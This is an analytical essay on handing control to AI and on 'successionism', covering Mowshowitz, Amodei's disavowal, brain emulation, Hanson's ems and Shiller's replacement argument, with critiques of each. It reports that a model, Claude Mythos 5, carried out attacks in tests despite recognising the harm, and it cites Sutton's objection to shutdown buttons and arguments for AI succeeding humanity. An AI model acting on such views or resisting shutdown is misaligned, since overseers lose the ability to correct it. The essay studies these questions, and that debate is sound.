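In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) opposes handing control to AI but thinks other opponents have no workable plan. As far as he can tell, every alternative except not building superintelligence either involves something worse or would quickly collapse. He says AI companies know that people don't want a handover, and that the companies talk about democracy in the hope that someone will find an answer later.

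Mowshowitz discusses one alternative from Boaz Barak, co-author of *Five Worlds of AI*, who wants people to stay in control with the help of AI monitors. Aligned AIs would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks people would soon lose control on the present course. His approach would require limiting the pace of progress, and Mowshowitz notes that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce such a limit. OpenAI's proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become have the same problem.

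Redwood Research argues that as AI improves, refusing to defer to it on more and more decisions becomes uncompetitive, and that eventually people can no longer control it anyway. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as "roon", as saying that it is easy to oppose handing over control in principle, but that organisations succeed by giving more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goals.

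These are good reasons to doubt that people can keep control of a superintelligence for long, but they don't show that a deliberate handover would go better. *AI 2040* requires rival governments to hold AI below a shared ceiling for years, because researchers would otherwise not have time to learn how to align it and make the handover safe. People could also use those years to improve other forms of control. A careful handover therefore depends on much of the same cooperation as its alternatives, though not for as long.

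### Amodei's disavowal

The dispute reached a wide audience on 25 November 2026, when Axios reported that many people at Anthropic think superintelligent AI should take over some of humanity's decisions. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will". According to Castro, he said that people should never give up self-determination or legitimate government for efficiency or security. He compared the case for handover to old arguments for autocracy, and said he would reject autocracy even if an autocrat made decisions more efficiently. Axios stood by its report.

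Amodei distinguishes between letting AI govern society and letting it complete whole tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He supports much of the second kind of automation, but he wants meaningful human supervision when AI helps build the next generation of AI. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" for commercial and political advantage without changing what they build. Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports a similar warning from Alexandr Wang of Meta.

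Williams doesn't believe the disavowal. He thinks readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's own writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have stated it much more explicitly. Critics also point to an old Anthropic slide that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Lovely says the slide came to light in litigation.

Mowshowitz, who does not want to defend handover, thinks the denial matches everything Amodei has said in public. He dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it had full corporate approval or reflected Amodei's own view. Colleagues' statements are better evidence about Anthropic than about its chief executive, and a 2023 slide is weak evidence about either in 2026. Amodei's sincerity may matter less than whether his distinction can hold, because an AI might design a new AI from beginning to end, and that work also shapes who will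 have power afterwards.

The Straits Times reports that Claude was writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September. Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, wants companies to tell the government how much of their AI development they have automated. These disclosures could show whether control was passing to AI, even at a company whose leaders all opposed it.

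## What kinds of successor could humans have?

A successor is a being or civilisation that replaces humanity as the main influence on the future. Writers have described four ways this could happen. People could merge with machines, copy their brains into computers, raise robots in human culture, or leave the future to AI trained on human writing. The successor might inherit a person's memories and character, a culture, a set of aims, or nothing.

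### Merging with machines

Kurzweil expects technology to keep accelerating steadily, with no sharp line between people and their successors. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels will connect it to outside computers during the 2030s, and that by 2045 people will have expanded their intelligence about a millionfold.

At first, a person who merged with a machine would keep all her memories and character, because her brain would still be there. But only the machine part could grow. Suppose her brain does 100 units of thinking a day, while the machine starts at one unit and doubles every year. After seven years the machine does more than the brain, and after seventeen it does 99.9% of the total. No single upgrade replaced her, but what she passes on now depends on whether the machine part still serves the aims her brain formed.

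Present implants are far from this. The physician Max Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that they usually record up to 1,000 of the about 86 billion neurons in a human brain, and that inserting them damages tissue.

The roboticist Hans Moravec wanted to move the mind out of the brain altogether. He argues in *After Life* (Moravec, 1989) that even a brain in a perfect robot body would keep its worst handicap, a limited and fixed intelligence.

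### Copying a brain

To make a brain emulation, researchers would scan a brain, work out from the scan how each part behaves, and then simulate all the parts together. The scan destroys the brain, because technicians have to preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each one. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice to produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

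*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches the brain's outputs by any method that works. An emulation produces them through the same internal causes as the brain, so it is more likely to behave like the original in new situations.

The largest complete connectome so far is that of a male fruit fly. It includes the nerve cord that controls the body, and has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026). Although AI did much of the tracing, the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

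A connectome alone isn't enough to simulate a brain. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that it gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of each cell. Modellers have to guess these or fit them to other data. In 2024 one group gave every neuron in a fly's brain identical properties and tuned a single number for the strength of all the connections. Even this crude model reproduced parts of a fly's response to sugar.

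Newer models add a body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The company says it used separately trained controllers to move the legs, chose by hand how strongly the brain steers them, and largely left out learning, hormones and hunger. A more detailed model, which researchers presented at a neuroscience conference in November, links the nerve cord to each of 96 leg muscles and to thousands of sensory bristles and other receptors. 许悦 (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* that when the researchers prompted this model to turn, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity similar to that of living flies.

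Neural activity that matches the original's is better evidence of a faithful brain copy than lifelike movement is. In *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026), four researchers connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The virtual fly walked very realistically even though worms have no legs, because the training had supplied the skill that the worm's wiring lacked.

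### What is missing for a human brain

A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons as the fly mapped in the largest connectome. The biggest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped in comparable detail is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their report, people had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in that piece. Images of a whole human brain would fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives.

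Recording a living brain is even harder. The best optical methods measure about a million cells 20 times a second. Schons calculates that a whole human brain would need 17.2 trillion measurements a second, 860,000 times as many. He expects researchers to infer how human neurons behave from their structure and chemistry instead, but calls this approach speculative.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle than data. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. They had to estimate the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and gave each neuron a tenth to a fifth of the connections a real neuron has. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed.

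An emulation would also have to change with experience as a brain does. A forum memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), identifies the rules by which connections change over hours and days as the critical uncertainty. An emulation without these rules couldn't form new memories. If the rules were slightly wrong, it might be recognisable but have a different personality and moods, like a person after long use of a drug. Nobody has shown that a scan captures memories. Carboncopies, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, helps run a campaign offering $100,000 for the first demonstration of reading a non-trivial memory from a preserved brain.

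Schons's optimistic guess is that the first human emulation will arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, though he says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He expects it to combine data from many brains, so it would pass on human nature in general but not any particular person's memories or character.

### Would the copy be the same person?

Moravec imagined copying a person through an operation designed to convince her that she would survive. A robot surgeon scans the top layer of her brain while she is awake and writes a program that imitates it. She can press a button that lets the program take over from that layer for a moment. If she notices no difference, the surgeon connects the program permanently, removes the cells and moves down to the next layer. By the end her skull is empty. Her old body then dies, and she opens her eyes in a new one.

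Philosophers often imagine the replacement happening one neuron at a time. Replacing one neuron with a part that does the same job surely doesn't kill Ann, and it seems that no later replacement does either. She still might not survive all of them, because small changes can add up, just as removing single grains eventually leaves no heap of sand. Ann's own report doesn't settle whether she survives, because a program that reproduces her brain's signals exactly will make her say that she feels the same whether or not she does. Searle, who doubts that a simulated brain would have a mind, imagined a patient whose experience fades while his voice keeps saying that all is well.

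Another problem is that once Ann's mind is a program, a company could start it on two machines at once. Both copies would remember her childhood and claim her house, and neither would have a better claim to be Ann. But if both were Ann, they would be the same person, even though after a day each would know things the other didn't.

The main answers differ on what a person is.

| View | Gradual replacement | Two copies |
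|---|---|---|
| A person is a living body or brain | Ann has died and the machine is someone new | Neither is Ann |
| A person continues if her memories and character do, provided that only one continuer exists | Ann survives | Neither is Ann, though either alone would have been |
| A person is a pattern that can run anywhere | Ann survives | Both start as Ann and then diverge |
| Being the same person is not what matters | Ann keeps what matters, whatever we call the result | Both copies carry on what matters |

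Moravec held the pattern view, which is hard to accept if the scan leaves Ann's brain unharmed. She would still be sitting in the chair, and few people in her place would agree to be killed because a copy was running next door. The second view also has an odd result, because Ann's survival depends on whether a technician in another building starts a second copy. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from such cases that we care too much about identity. If one copy would be as good for Ann as ordinary survival, he thought, a second copy can't make the result as bad as death.

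No experiment on the copies could decide between these views, because all of them are compatible with the same behaviour. The answer matters a great deal to Ann, who has to decide whether to be scanned, but it has much less bearing on whether human values last. A copy who isn't Ann could still love Ann's children and vote as she would have.

### Hanson's economy of emulations

The economist Robin Hanson asks in *The Age of Em* (2016) what would happen if emulations, which he calls ems, became cheap to copy before anyone built another kind of human-level AI. Suppose an emulated accountant earns 50,000 a year and costs 1,000 to run. Her owner gains 49,000 a year from each copy and so makes more. The wage falls as more accountants compete for work, but making another copy remains profitable until the wage is close to 1,000.

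The table assumes that clients always spend 50 billion a year on accounting in total.

| Copies | Wage per copy | Total running costs | Owners' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50,000 | 1 billion | 49 billion |
| 10 million | 5,000 | 10 billion | 40 billion |
| 25 million | 2,000 | 25 billion | 25 billion |
| 50 million | 1,000 | 50 billion | 0 |

Owners of emulated accountants lose as a group by making more copies. But when there are ten million copies, a small owner still gains about 4,000 a year by adding one, and her rivals bear nearly all of the resulting drop in wages. A single company that owned every copy would have no reason to make more than the first million.

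In an interview for Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans*, Hanson adds two items to the wage. The first is the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies. If training costs 500,000 and each copy works for a year, it adds 50 to the wage when there are 10,000 copies and 50,000 when there are ten. The second is whatever extra pay it takes to get two capable ems to compete for the same kind of job.

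This is the trap that Thomas Malthus described in 1798, in which population grows faster than output and wages fall to near subsistence. According to an Econlib review, Malthus's model has been a colossal failure for biological people but would finally apply once people can copy minds like software. Better technology could keep wages up for a while by making each worker more productive, as Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues about AI workers in general. But if copying takes minutes, owners can respond to any rise in wages by making more copies.

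The result depends on cheap copying, competition and the absence of any limit on numbers, and each of these could fail.

- **Copying might be expensive.** The forum memo estimates that one emulation running at normal speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 of the chips that AI companies use. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, 20,000 of them cost about $350 million a year, and nobody would copy an accountant who earns 50,000. The cost would have to halve more than eighteen times to reach 1,000.
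- **Workers might not undercut one another.** Ems could hold out for more, as members of a trade union do. Reviewing the book, Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016) notes that Hanson's ems can restrain wage competition to some extent, and reads him as hinting at wages nearer 50% above subsistence than 1%.
- **Governments might limit numbers.** In the table, a cap of two million copies would keep the wage at 25,000. But a country without a cap could offer much cheaper accountants.

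The order in which technologies arrive also matters. If ordinary AI could already do the accounts for 500 a year, emulated accountants would never earn enough to cover their running costs, and people would need some other reason to run emulations.

Hanson expects biological people to live comfortably on the margins of em society, while most ems work nearly all the time and most copies last only for one short task. Biological people would depend on what they owned, since they couldn't live on an em's wage.

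### How a human copy could stop being human

An accurate emulation starts with human values because it starts as a human mind. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that an emulation would be aligned or mostly aligned in this sense, but warns that it would be very powerful, cut off from the rest of humanity, and able to modify itself.

Competition could change which values are common in a population, even if no individual's values change. Suppose companies have scanned the brains of Ann, who wants her evenings free, and Bo, who is happy to work twice as long. A copy of either costs the same to run, so employers make a million copies of Bo and hardly any of Ann. All the workers still have human values, but nearly all of them have Bo's.

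Emulations would also have reasons to alter themselves. Moravec imagines a person whose mind runs a thousand times faster than before. A dropped cup now seems to take minutes to fall, so one of her first changes is to make herself less easily bored. She then enlarges her memory, because she experiences most of a lifetime every month. Later she exchanges skills and memories with other people, until most of what she remembers happened to somebody else. She has a sensible reason for every change, but little of her original character may remain.

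### Moravec's mind children

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec predicted that intelligent machines would take over human culture and carry it on without human genes. This proposal, his best known, doesn't require anyone to copy a brain.

He expected robots to learn much as animals and children do. A robot would receive one kind of signal for success and another for trouble, and would learn to avoid whatever tended to come before trouble. If it vacuumed while people were using the room, they could say "bad" until it stopped. It would also have an internal model of the world, so it could learn from imagining a fall downstairs instead of actually falling. If its designers made it register trouble whenever it predicted that someone would be distressed, it would learn to be kind.

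Moravec (1999), in *Robot*, writes that machines which learn our skills and "share our goals and values" would be children of our minds, and that people will want them to go further than their parents did. The comparison is weakest on shared goals. Evolution has prepared a human child's brain for attachment and sympathy, but a robot would have only what its designers gave it, so it could learn all of people's skills without caring about them. Mind children would inherit knowledge and culture, but they would share people's aims only if someone had worked out how to pass those on.

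### Heir or mimic?

Today's AI learned human culture mostly from text, without being raised in a family. Some people see it as humanity's heir because it learned that culture, while others see only a good imitation.

Zanichelli and colleagues support the second view with the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could reproduce her style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably make up something plausible. A diary contains far less information than its writer's brain, and many different minds could have written the same pages. Schons similarly says in Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that language models are in a sense brain simulators, while an emulation would replicate the architecture that produced the behaviour.

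This is a good argument that the model isn't a copy of the diarist, but an heir doesn't have to be a copy. Anyone who learns geometry inherits something from Euclid without having his memories, and that inheritance reached us through text. Culture has always passed between people through what they say, write and do, because they can't directly transfer what is in their brains. Character can pass through text too, as when Bing's Sydney personality turned up in other companies' models.

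It is harder to tell whether AI has inherited human aims or only knowledge of them. In tests, Claude Mythos 5 carried out attacks even though it could recognise the harm, which suggests that an AI can learn about human aims without adopting them. But people also fall short of their stated values, so the attacks don't show that the model is only imitating people.

AI also inherits human culture selectively. Most people who have ever lived left no writing, and after a model has learned from text, its developer trains it further towards a character it has chosen. Current AI therefore inherits much of human culture but is not the heir of any particular person, and it is still uncertain how far it shares human aims.

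### Which could come first, and who would have a say?

| Route | When it might arrive | What say today's people might keep |
|---|---|---|
| AI trained on human writing | It already exists and is improving quickly | Companies and governments choose its training; most other people have little say |
| Mind children | Moravec expected human-level machines by 2040 | People shape the early generations, and later ones design their own successors |
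| Merging | Kurzweil expects it to begin in the 2030s | Those who merge keep a say while their own aims still guide the machine part |
| Brain emulation | By the late 2040s on Schons's optimistic estimate | Those whom someone scans, if their copies count as them |

The routes that could preserve a particular person are slower than the one that passes on only culture. According to the forum memo, it is very unlikely that anyone will scan a whole human brain before human-level AI arrives. In the memo's forecast, a human emulation would take at least about another year even with help from superintelligent AI, because researchers would still have to grow neurons for experiments, test the whole process on mice and prepare the tissue chemically.

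AI would therefore probably be running much of the world before the first emulation existed. Whoever controlled that AI, or the AI itself if nobody did, could decide whom to scan, how many copies to run and whether the copies could vote. A long pause in AI development would give merging and emulation time to catch up, but people would still have to decide who went first. If one billionaire paid for a million copies of himself and nobody else had any, the successors would be human in origin, but almost nobody alive today would have any say in what they did.

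## Would it be bad if AI replaced humanity?

Successionists hold that it would be acceptable, or even good, for worthy artificial successors to replace humanity. This goes further than handing power to an AI that looks after people, because eventually no people would be left. Most readers will find the idea repellent, but it has serious defenders, whose arguments are harder to answer than they seem.

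### Inevitable, permissible or good?

Someone who talks about AI replacing humanity may mean that it will happen whatever people do, that people would do nothing wrong by letting it happen, or that it would make the world better. Each claim needs its own argument. Death is inevitable, for example, but that doesn't make it good or make killing permissible.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, won the Turing Award, the highest award in computing, in 2025. That September he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

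1. No government or organisation runs the world, and people don't agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Even if all four steps are right, they don't show that humanity will disappear. Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to AI-enhanced people, but a species can lose power without dying out. Chimpanzees, for example, still exist even though humans have power over them. The first step is also weaker than it looks, because countries phased out ozone-destroying chemicals without a world government.

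Sutton also thinks people should welcome the change. In his history of the universe, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets produced life, and life is now producing designed minds. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers could understand an artificial mind and improve it on purpose. He says people can choose to see such minds as their offspring and be proud of them. Sutton's talk abstract, *The future of AI*, calls AI the inevitable next big step, "in which case it should be embraced". But an inevitable change can still be unwelcome, and people can prepare to limit its harm, as they do when they build walls before a flood.

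Patel objected that kinship isn't enough, since the Nazis were human and nobody would want to hand power to a generation of them. Sutton replied that most people have little control over the world anyway, that humanity's record is poor, and that any change should be voluntary. That last condition is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument that nobody can stop succession, because then it won't be voluntary for people who don't want it.

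Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes Sutton asking whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his argument that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. If AIs are conscious, these arguments are good reasons to treat them well once they exist, but not reasons to create them or make way for them.

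### A worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, thinks only some kinds of AI should replace people. His podcast, The Trajectory, is about posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". His two main criteria are consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis, by which he means the ability to keep developing new powers and kinds of experience. A paper-clip maximiser that felt nothing would fail the first test, however powerful it became.

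Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes the case Faggella made at a symposium in New York. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He thought people should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further, with joys and forms of value that people can't imagine.

The comparison leaves out that people, unlike torches, have interests. A torch can also light another without going out, so the image better supports creating conscious AI alongside people than replacing them. To justify replacing people, successionists need a reason why people and conscious AI can't share the world.

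### Shiller's argument

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), gives competition for resources as that reason. His argument has five premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds with every morally relevant feature of natural ones, including consciousness.
2. They will be able to leave out human afflictions such as ageing, cruelty and impossible desires, so these beings could have much better lives than people do.
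3. The land, energy and materials that keep people alive would do more good if they supported artificial lives instead.
4. Humanity could die out in relative comfort, at a comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.
5. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.

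Shiller concludes that once people can create such beings, they should engineer their own extinction. He imagines a shrinking population that raises artificial children instead of human ones, and he rules out force and suicide. He doesn't want to stop anyone from having children, and he leaves open whether replacement is a duty or just the decent thing to do.

The first four premises are mostly predictions. The fifth, which Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle, turns them into a recommendation, so the argument depends most on it. His defense of it starts from a claim few people dispute, that it is wrong to get rich by ruining the climate for later generations.

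Suppose a polluting policy would lead to a million people in 2150 with a well-being of 40 out of 100, and a clean policy would lead to a million different people with a well-being of 60. Nobody born under the polluting policy would have been better off under the clean one, because they wouldn't have existed. If polluting is still wrong, Shiller argues, it must be because the resulting population is worse off. The same reason would favour creating a million artificial beings with a well-being of 95 over a million people with a well-being of 60.

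However, choosing which human population will exist is different from choosing whether there will be one. Suppose the people of a small island expect their descendants to have a quality of life of 60. If they stopped having children, settlers from elsewhere would move in, and the settlers' descendants would have a quality of life of 95. Few of us would say the islanders should die out. Everyone in this example is human, so our reluctance can't be prejudice against machines. Shiller could still call it prejudice in favour of one's own group. Whether such partiality is ever justified is probably the deepest disagreement in the debate.

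The fourth premise is also doubtful. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people do, from curing cancer to writing novels, would lose its point if they knew humanity was about to end. Shiller answers that the last humans would have their artificial children for company. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, similarly argues that human-like beings who carry on after us could make our lives more meaningful. Such successors might comfort people who came to see the AIs as their own, but people could have the same comfort without humanity dying out.

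Extinction without force would also need almost everyone's agreement. If 99% of today's eight billion people decided not to have children, 80 million would remain. If each couple among them had three children, and every later generation did the same, the population would pass eight billion again within twelve generations. Shiller would accept keeping a token number of humans in small communities for the sake of diversity, but somebody would have to stop those communities from growing.

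He has better answers to two other objections. The first is that struggle and imperfection give life its depth. He replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever struggles make a life better, and that it would be surprising if humans already had exactly the right amount. The second is that medicine could improve people instead. He thinks that building a good life from scratch would be easier than repairing an evolved body, and that even perfected people would need farmland.

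Shiller allows that someone who can't accept the conclusion may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. He suggests that they could deny that people could create artificial minds or know that they had, find something irreplaceable in humans, or hold that people owe future generations very little.

### How many people believe this?

The symposium where Faggella spoke took place in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox reports that attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and staff of think tanks that help shape US policy. One researcher from a major AI company said it was fine if humans didn't survive, because AI had learned from human text and so the human spirit would live on.

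Attending the event is weak evidence of agreement, though. Some attendees hoped to merge with machines, and not all accepted the successionist label. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI should remain a tool. Vox calls the view highly influential but doesn't estimate how many people hold it. In an interview summarised by Qureshi (2026), the journalist Jasmine Sun says she has found several motives among AI developers, including building a worthy successor, optimism about humanity's future and a belief that nobody can stop the technology.

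The idea of AI replacing humanity has had prominent supporters for at least a decade. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats Tegmark's account of a 2015 party at which Google co-founder Larry Page told Elon Musk that digital life was the desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded "effective accelerationism" in 2022, has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

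Musk's remarks are easy to misread. Arena's *The Silicon Man* quotes a 2014 post in which he hoped that humanity was not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" (a boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main one), and a 2025 post in which he said this increasingly seemed to be the case. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), he said in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence beyond Earth could count as a success for humanity, though he was still concerned about safety.

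Two months later, on *Tablet* magazine's podcast, Musk declined to describe humanity as only a bootloader. According to Ifeng's report, his reason was that digital superintelligence hasn't yet proved reliable, whereas people have shown that they can survive on Earth. In Huxiu's transcript, he sides with humanity and hopes that superintelligence will protect it. So he may think humanity's main historical role will be to create AI, but he doesn't want AI to replace humanity.

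### Dying out and being gone

An AI takeover that killed everyone would wrong its victims whatever came afterwards. It is wrong to kill one person to create ten happier ones, and it is still wrong to kill eight billion people to create happier successors. Forcibly sterilising people would also wrong them by denying them the families they wanted. These objections apply to any replacement people haven't agreed to, including one that developers risk by building AI they can't control, but they don't apply to Shiller's voluntary version.

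The philosopher Émile Torres separates how bad it would be to go extinct from how bad it would be to be extinct, much as a person can fear dying without fearing being dead. Some philosophers think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. Others think that what the world would lack afterwards also matters, and a few think the world would be better without people. The table applies these views to two cases.

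| What matters about extinction | AI kills everyone | People freely die out, leaving conscious, happy successors |
|---|---|---|
| Only suffering and early deaths | Terrible | Not bad |
| Also the well-being that would be missing afterwards | Terrible, and worse still if the AI feels nothing | Not bad, and perhaps an improvement |
| Also the loss of human life and culture in particular | Terrible | Bad |
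| The world would be better without humans | The killing is terrible, though the world is better afterwards | Good, if the successors don't repeat humanity's harms |

People who agree that extinction would be a catastrophe can disagree about succession because, as the last column shows, some of them use "humanity" to include any descendants of comparable moral worth, even artificial ones. They can campaign against human extinction and still be content for *Homo sapiens* to disappear if such descendants replace it.

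*“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) argues that the label hides how many people in Silicon Valley want posthumans to take over. Many who reject successionism still want this, provided that the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves and not newly built machines. Torres mentions that Altman has said people can survive superintelligence only by merging with it, and that Amodei has written that brain emulation might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits.

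Torres uses the term "coexistence view" for wanting posthumans to exist without wanting ordinary humans to disappear. Torres finds this view implausible, arguing that posthumans would have no use for ordinary people and would want the resources those people were taking up. This is a reasonable worry, but a prediction about what would happen doesn't show that Altman or Amodei wants humans to die out. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say in public that he wanted this.

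### Preferring one's own kind

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, agrees that a definition of moral value that counted only biological humans would be hard to justify. But she opposes successionism because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her family to strangers. She wouldn't let anyone kill or sterilise her relatives to make room for cleverer and kinder people.

She accepts gradual change if each generation comes from the last and endorses the next. Our ape ancestors became human in roughly this way. She contrasts this with an imagined case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become very clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees, and take over the planet. Their world might be good, but no descendants of the chimpanzees would live in it.

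Critics reply that having a preference doesn't justify it. People also have strong instincts to hurt their rivals, and they have often used loyalty to their own kind to excuse racism. Shiller likewise compares attachment to our species with bias in favour of one's own race or sex.

That comparison is strongest when partiality harms somebody. A mother may feed her own child before a stranger's, but she may not steal the stranger's food. Similarly, a preference for humans could justify refusing to die out for the sake of possible successors, but it couldn't justify cruelty to conscious AIs that already exist. Shiller might answer that the future victims of climate change don't exist yet either. But there will be people in 2150 whichever climate policy we choose, whereas artificial successors will exist only if somebody makes them.

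Partiality therefore seems a good defence against the claim that people ought to let AI replace them. It won't persuade someone who feels no closer to humans living 10,000 years from now than to AIs living then. It also gives conscious AIs, if there are any, just as good a reason to prefer their own kind.

### Would there be anyone there?

If AIs aren't conscious, nothing can feel good or bad to them, and on many accounts they can't have any well-being. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), the philosopher Alexandre Erler thinks few of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of everything, even if we played the piano brilliantly or finished a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He also doubts that a world containing only unconscious AIs would have much value, even if they kept making progress in science and art.

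Some philosophers think knowledge, achievement or friendship can be good for someone who feels nothing. But even they might hesitate to replace a world of conscious people with one where only those goods remained.

Successionists also face uncertainty about whether AIs would be conscious. Suppose an AI civilisation would contain ten times as much well-being as a human one if AIs are conscious, and none if they aren't. If the chance that they are conscious is 20%, its expected well-being is twice humanity's. Someone who cares only about expected well-being would choose replacement and accept an 80% chance of a world with no one conscious in it. Few people would take that risk, especially if they could wait for better evidence.

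Consciousness may not be enough either. Scott Alexander says in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* that he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were also clearly distinct individuals, and he asks whether they would have art, philosophy and curiosity. An AI whose only goal was to make paper clips would still study physics, because that would help it make more of them, but it might have no use for music.

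Successionists who use a more abstract measure of value face a worse problem. One common choice is complexity, because brains and societies are complex. A standard mathematical definition of something's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. By that measure, a million random letters are more complex than a million letters of Shakespeare, because the patterns in Shakespeare's text allow a shorter program to produce it. Anyone who tried to make the universe as complex as possible by this definition would fill it with random noise.

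Intelligence isn't much better as a measure of value. We don't think clever people's lives matter more than other people's, and we would save a child from a fire before a chess program. Verdon's appeal to the universe's drive towards greater intelligence has a different weakness, which is that what the universe tends to do doesn't determine what people should do. Physicists expect the universe to end up cold, dark and lifeless, for example, but nobody thinks we should therefore try to bring that about.

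### Successors as insurance

Someone can want humanity to survive and still want successors in case it doesn't. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, which people should preserve. If a worsening climate or an incurable virus made extinction likely, they propose building humanoid robots that would learn to imitate people's best qualities. This would work best in a slow disaster, because a sudden nuclear war would leave only the robots people had already prepared. They would let an algorithm choose which human traits to pass on, since people in such an emergency might never agree.

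In a commentary on this proposal, Erler worries that it would divert effort from preventing extinction, though he grants that having no plan for failure could be irresponsible. He also questions Lavazza and Vilaça's suggestion that a network of artificial successors might be able to stop a rogue superintelligence. If people had AIs they could trust to do that, he argues, those AIs could presumably save humanity as well.

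Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the rogue superintelligence might be a tolerable successor, because humans had made and educated it. Erler thinks this unlikely, since its developers would have designed it as a powerful tool, without trying to give it the qualities that make a life valuable. Lavazza and Vilaça would accept successors that were rational but not conscious, whereas Erler thinks the case for creating successors would be much stronger if they were conscious.

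Christiano considered a similar fallback in a 2018 essay, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* An AI that didn't share human aims might still flourish on its own terms, and people might be glad that it did. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance that people survive and keep control of their future.

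Christiano didn't think people should be happy for whatever AI they happened to build. People who compare AI to children imagine it spreading through the universe and making its own strange kind of art. Christiano thought it just as realistic to compare AI to a company and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of profit. Like the robot children in Tegmark's Descendants scenario, an AI might only pretend to be worthy.

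### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Three questions of fact matter to successionists as much as to their critics: whether machines can be conscious, whether their lives would go well, and whether they would leave people in peace. The first is a question of fact even if nobody ever finds a conclusive test. If machines can't be conscious, Shiller's first premise is false, and what Faggella calls the flame would end with humanity.

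Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. If we all knew that certain AIs were conscious, kind and far happier than any person, Shiller would still see a strong reason for people to make way for them, and Panickssery would still want a future for her own descendants. The two disagree about how much weight people may give to their own kind.

The factual questions are still worth answering first. Waiting will mean that some good lives are never lived if the successors would have been conscious and happy, but if people don't wait and the successors feel nothing, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

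## Would human values last?

Even a superintelligence that people controlled, or a successor they were proud of, would have to keep caring about the right things for a very long time. But some changes in values are improvements, so it matters what should last.

### What should persist?

In 1958, 4% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that they approved of marriage between black and white people. By 2021, 94% did. The concerns behind these opinions changed much less. People in both years valued love, family and fair treatment, but they disagreed about who deserved fair treatment.

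Someone who wants human values to last could mean present opinions, basic concerns like these, or people's ability to revise both. If people had preserved their opinions in 1958, we would still hold them. Preserving basic concerns leaves more room for progress, though it doesn't settle how to weigh them when they conflict. Preserving the ability to revise guarantees no particular result, and a society might argue itself into something we would find appalling through steps that each looked reasonable. But without that ability, nobody could correct mistaken opinions or concerns. It is probably sensible to keep the concerns and the ability to revise them, but few of the opinions.

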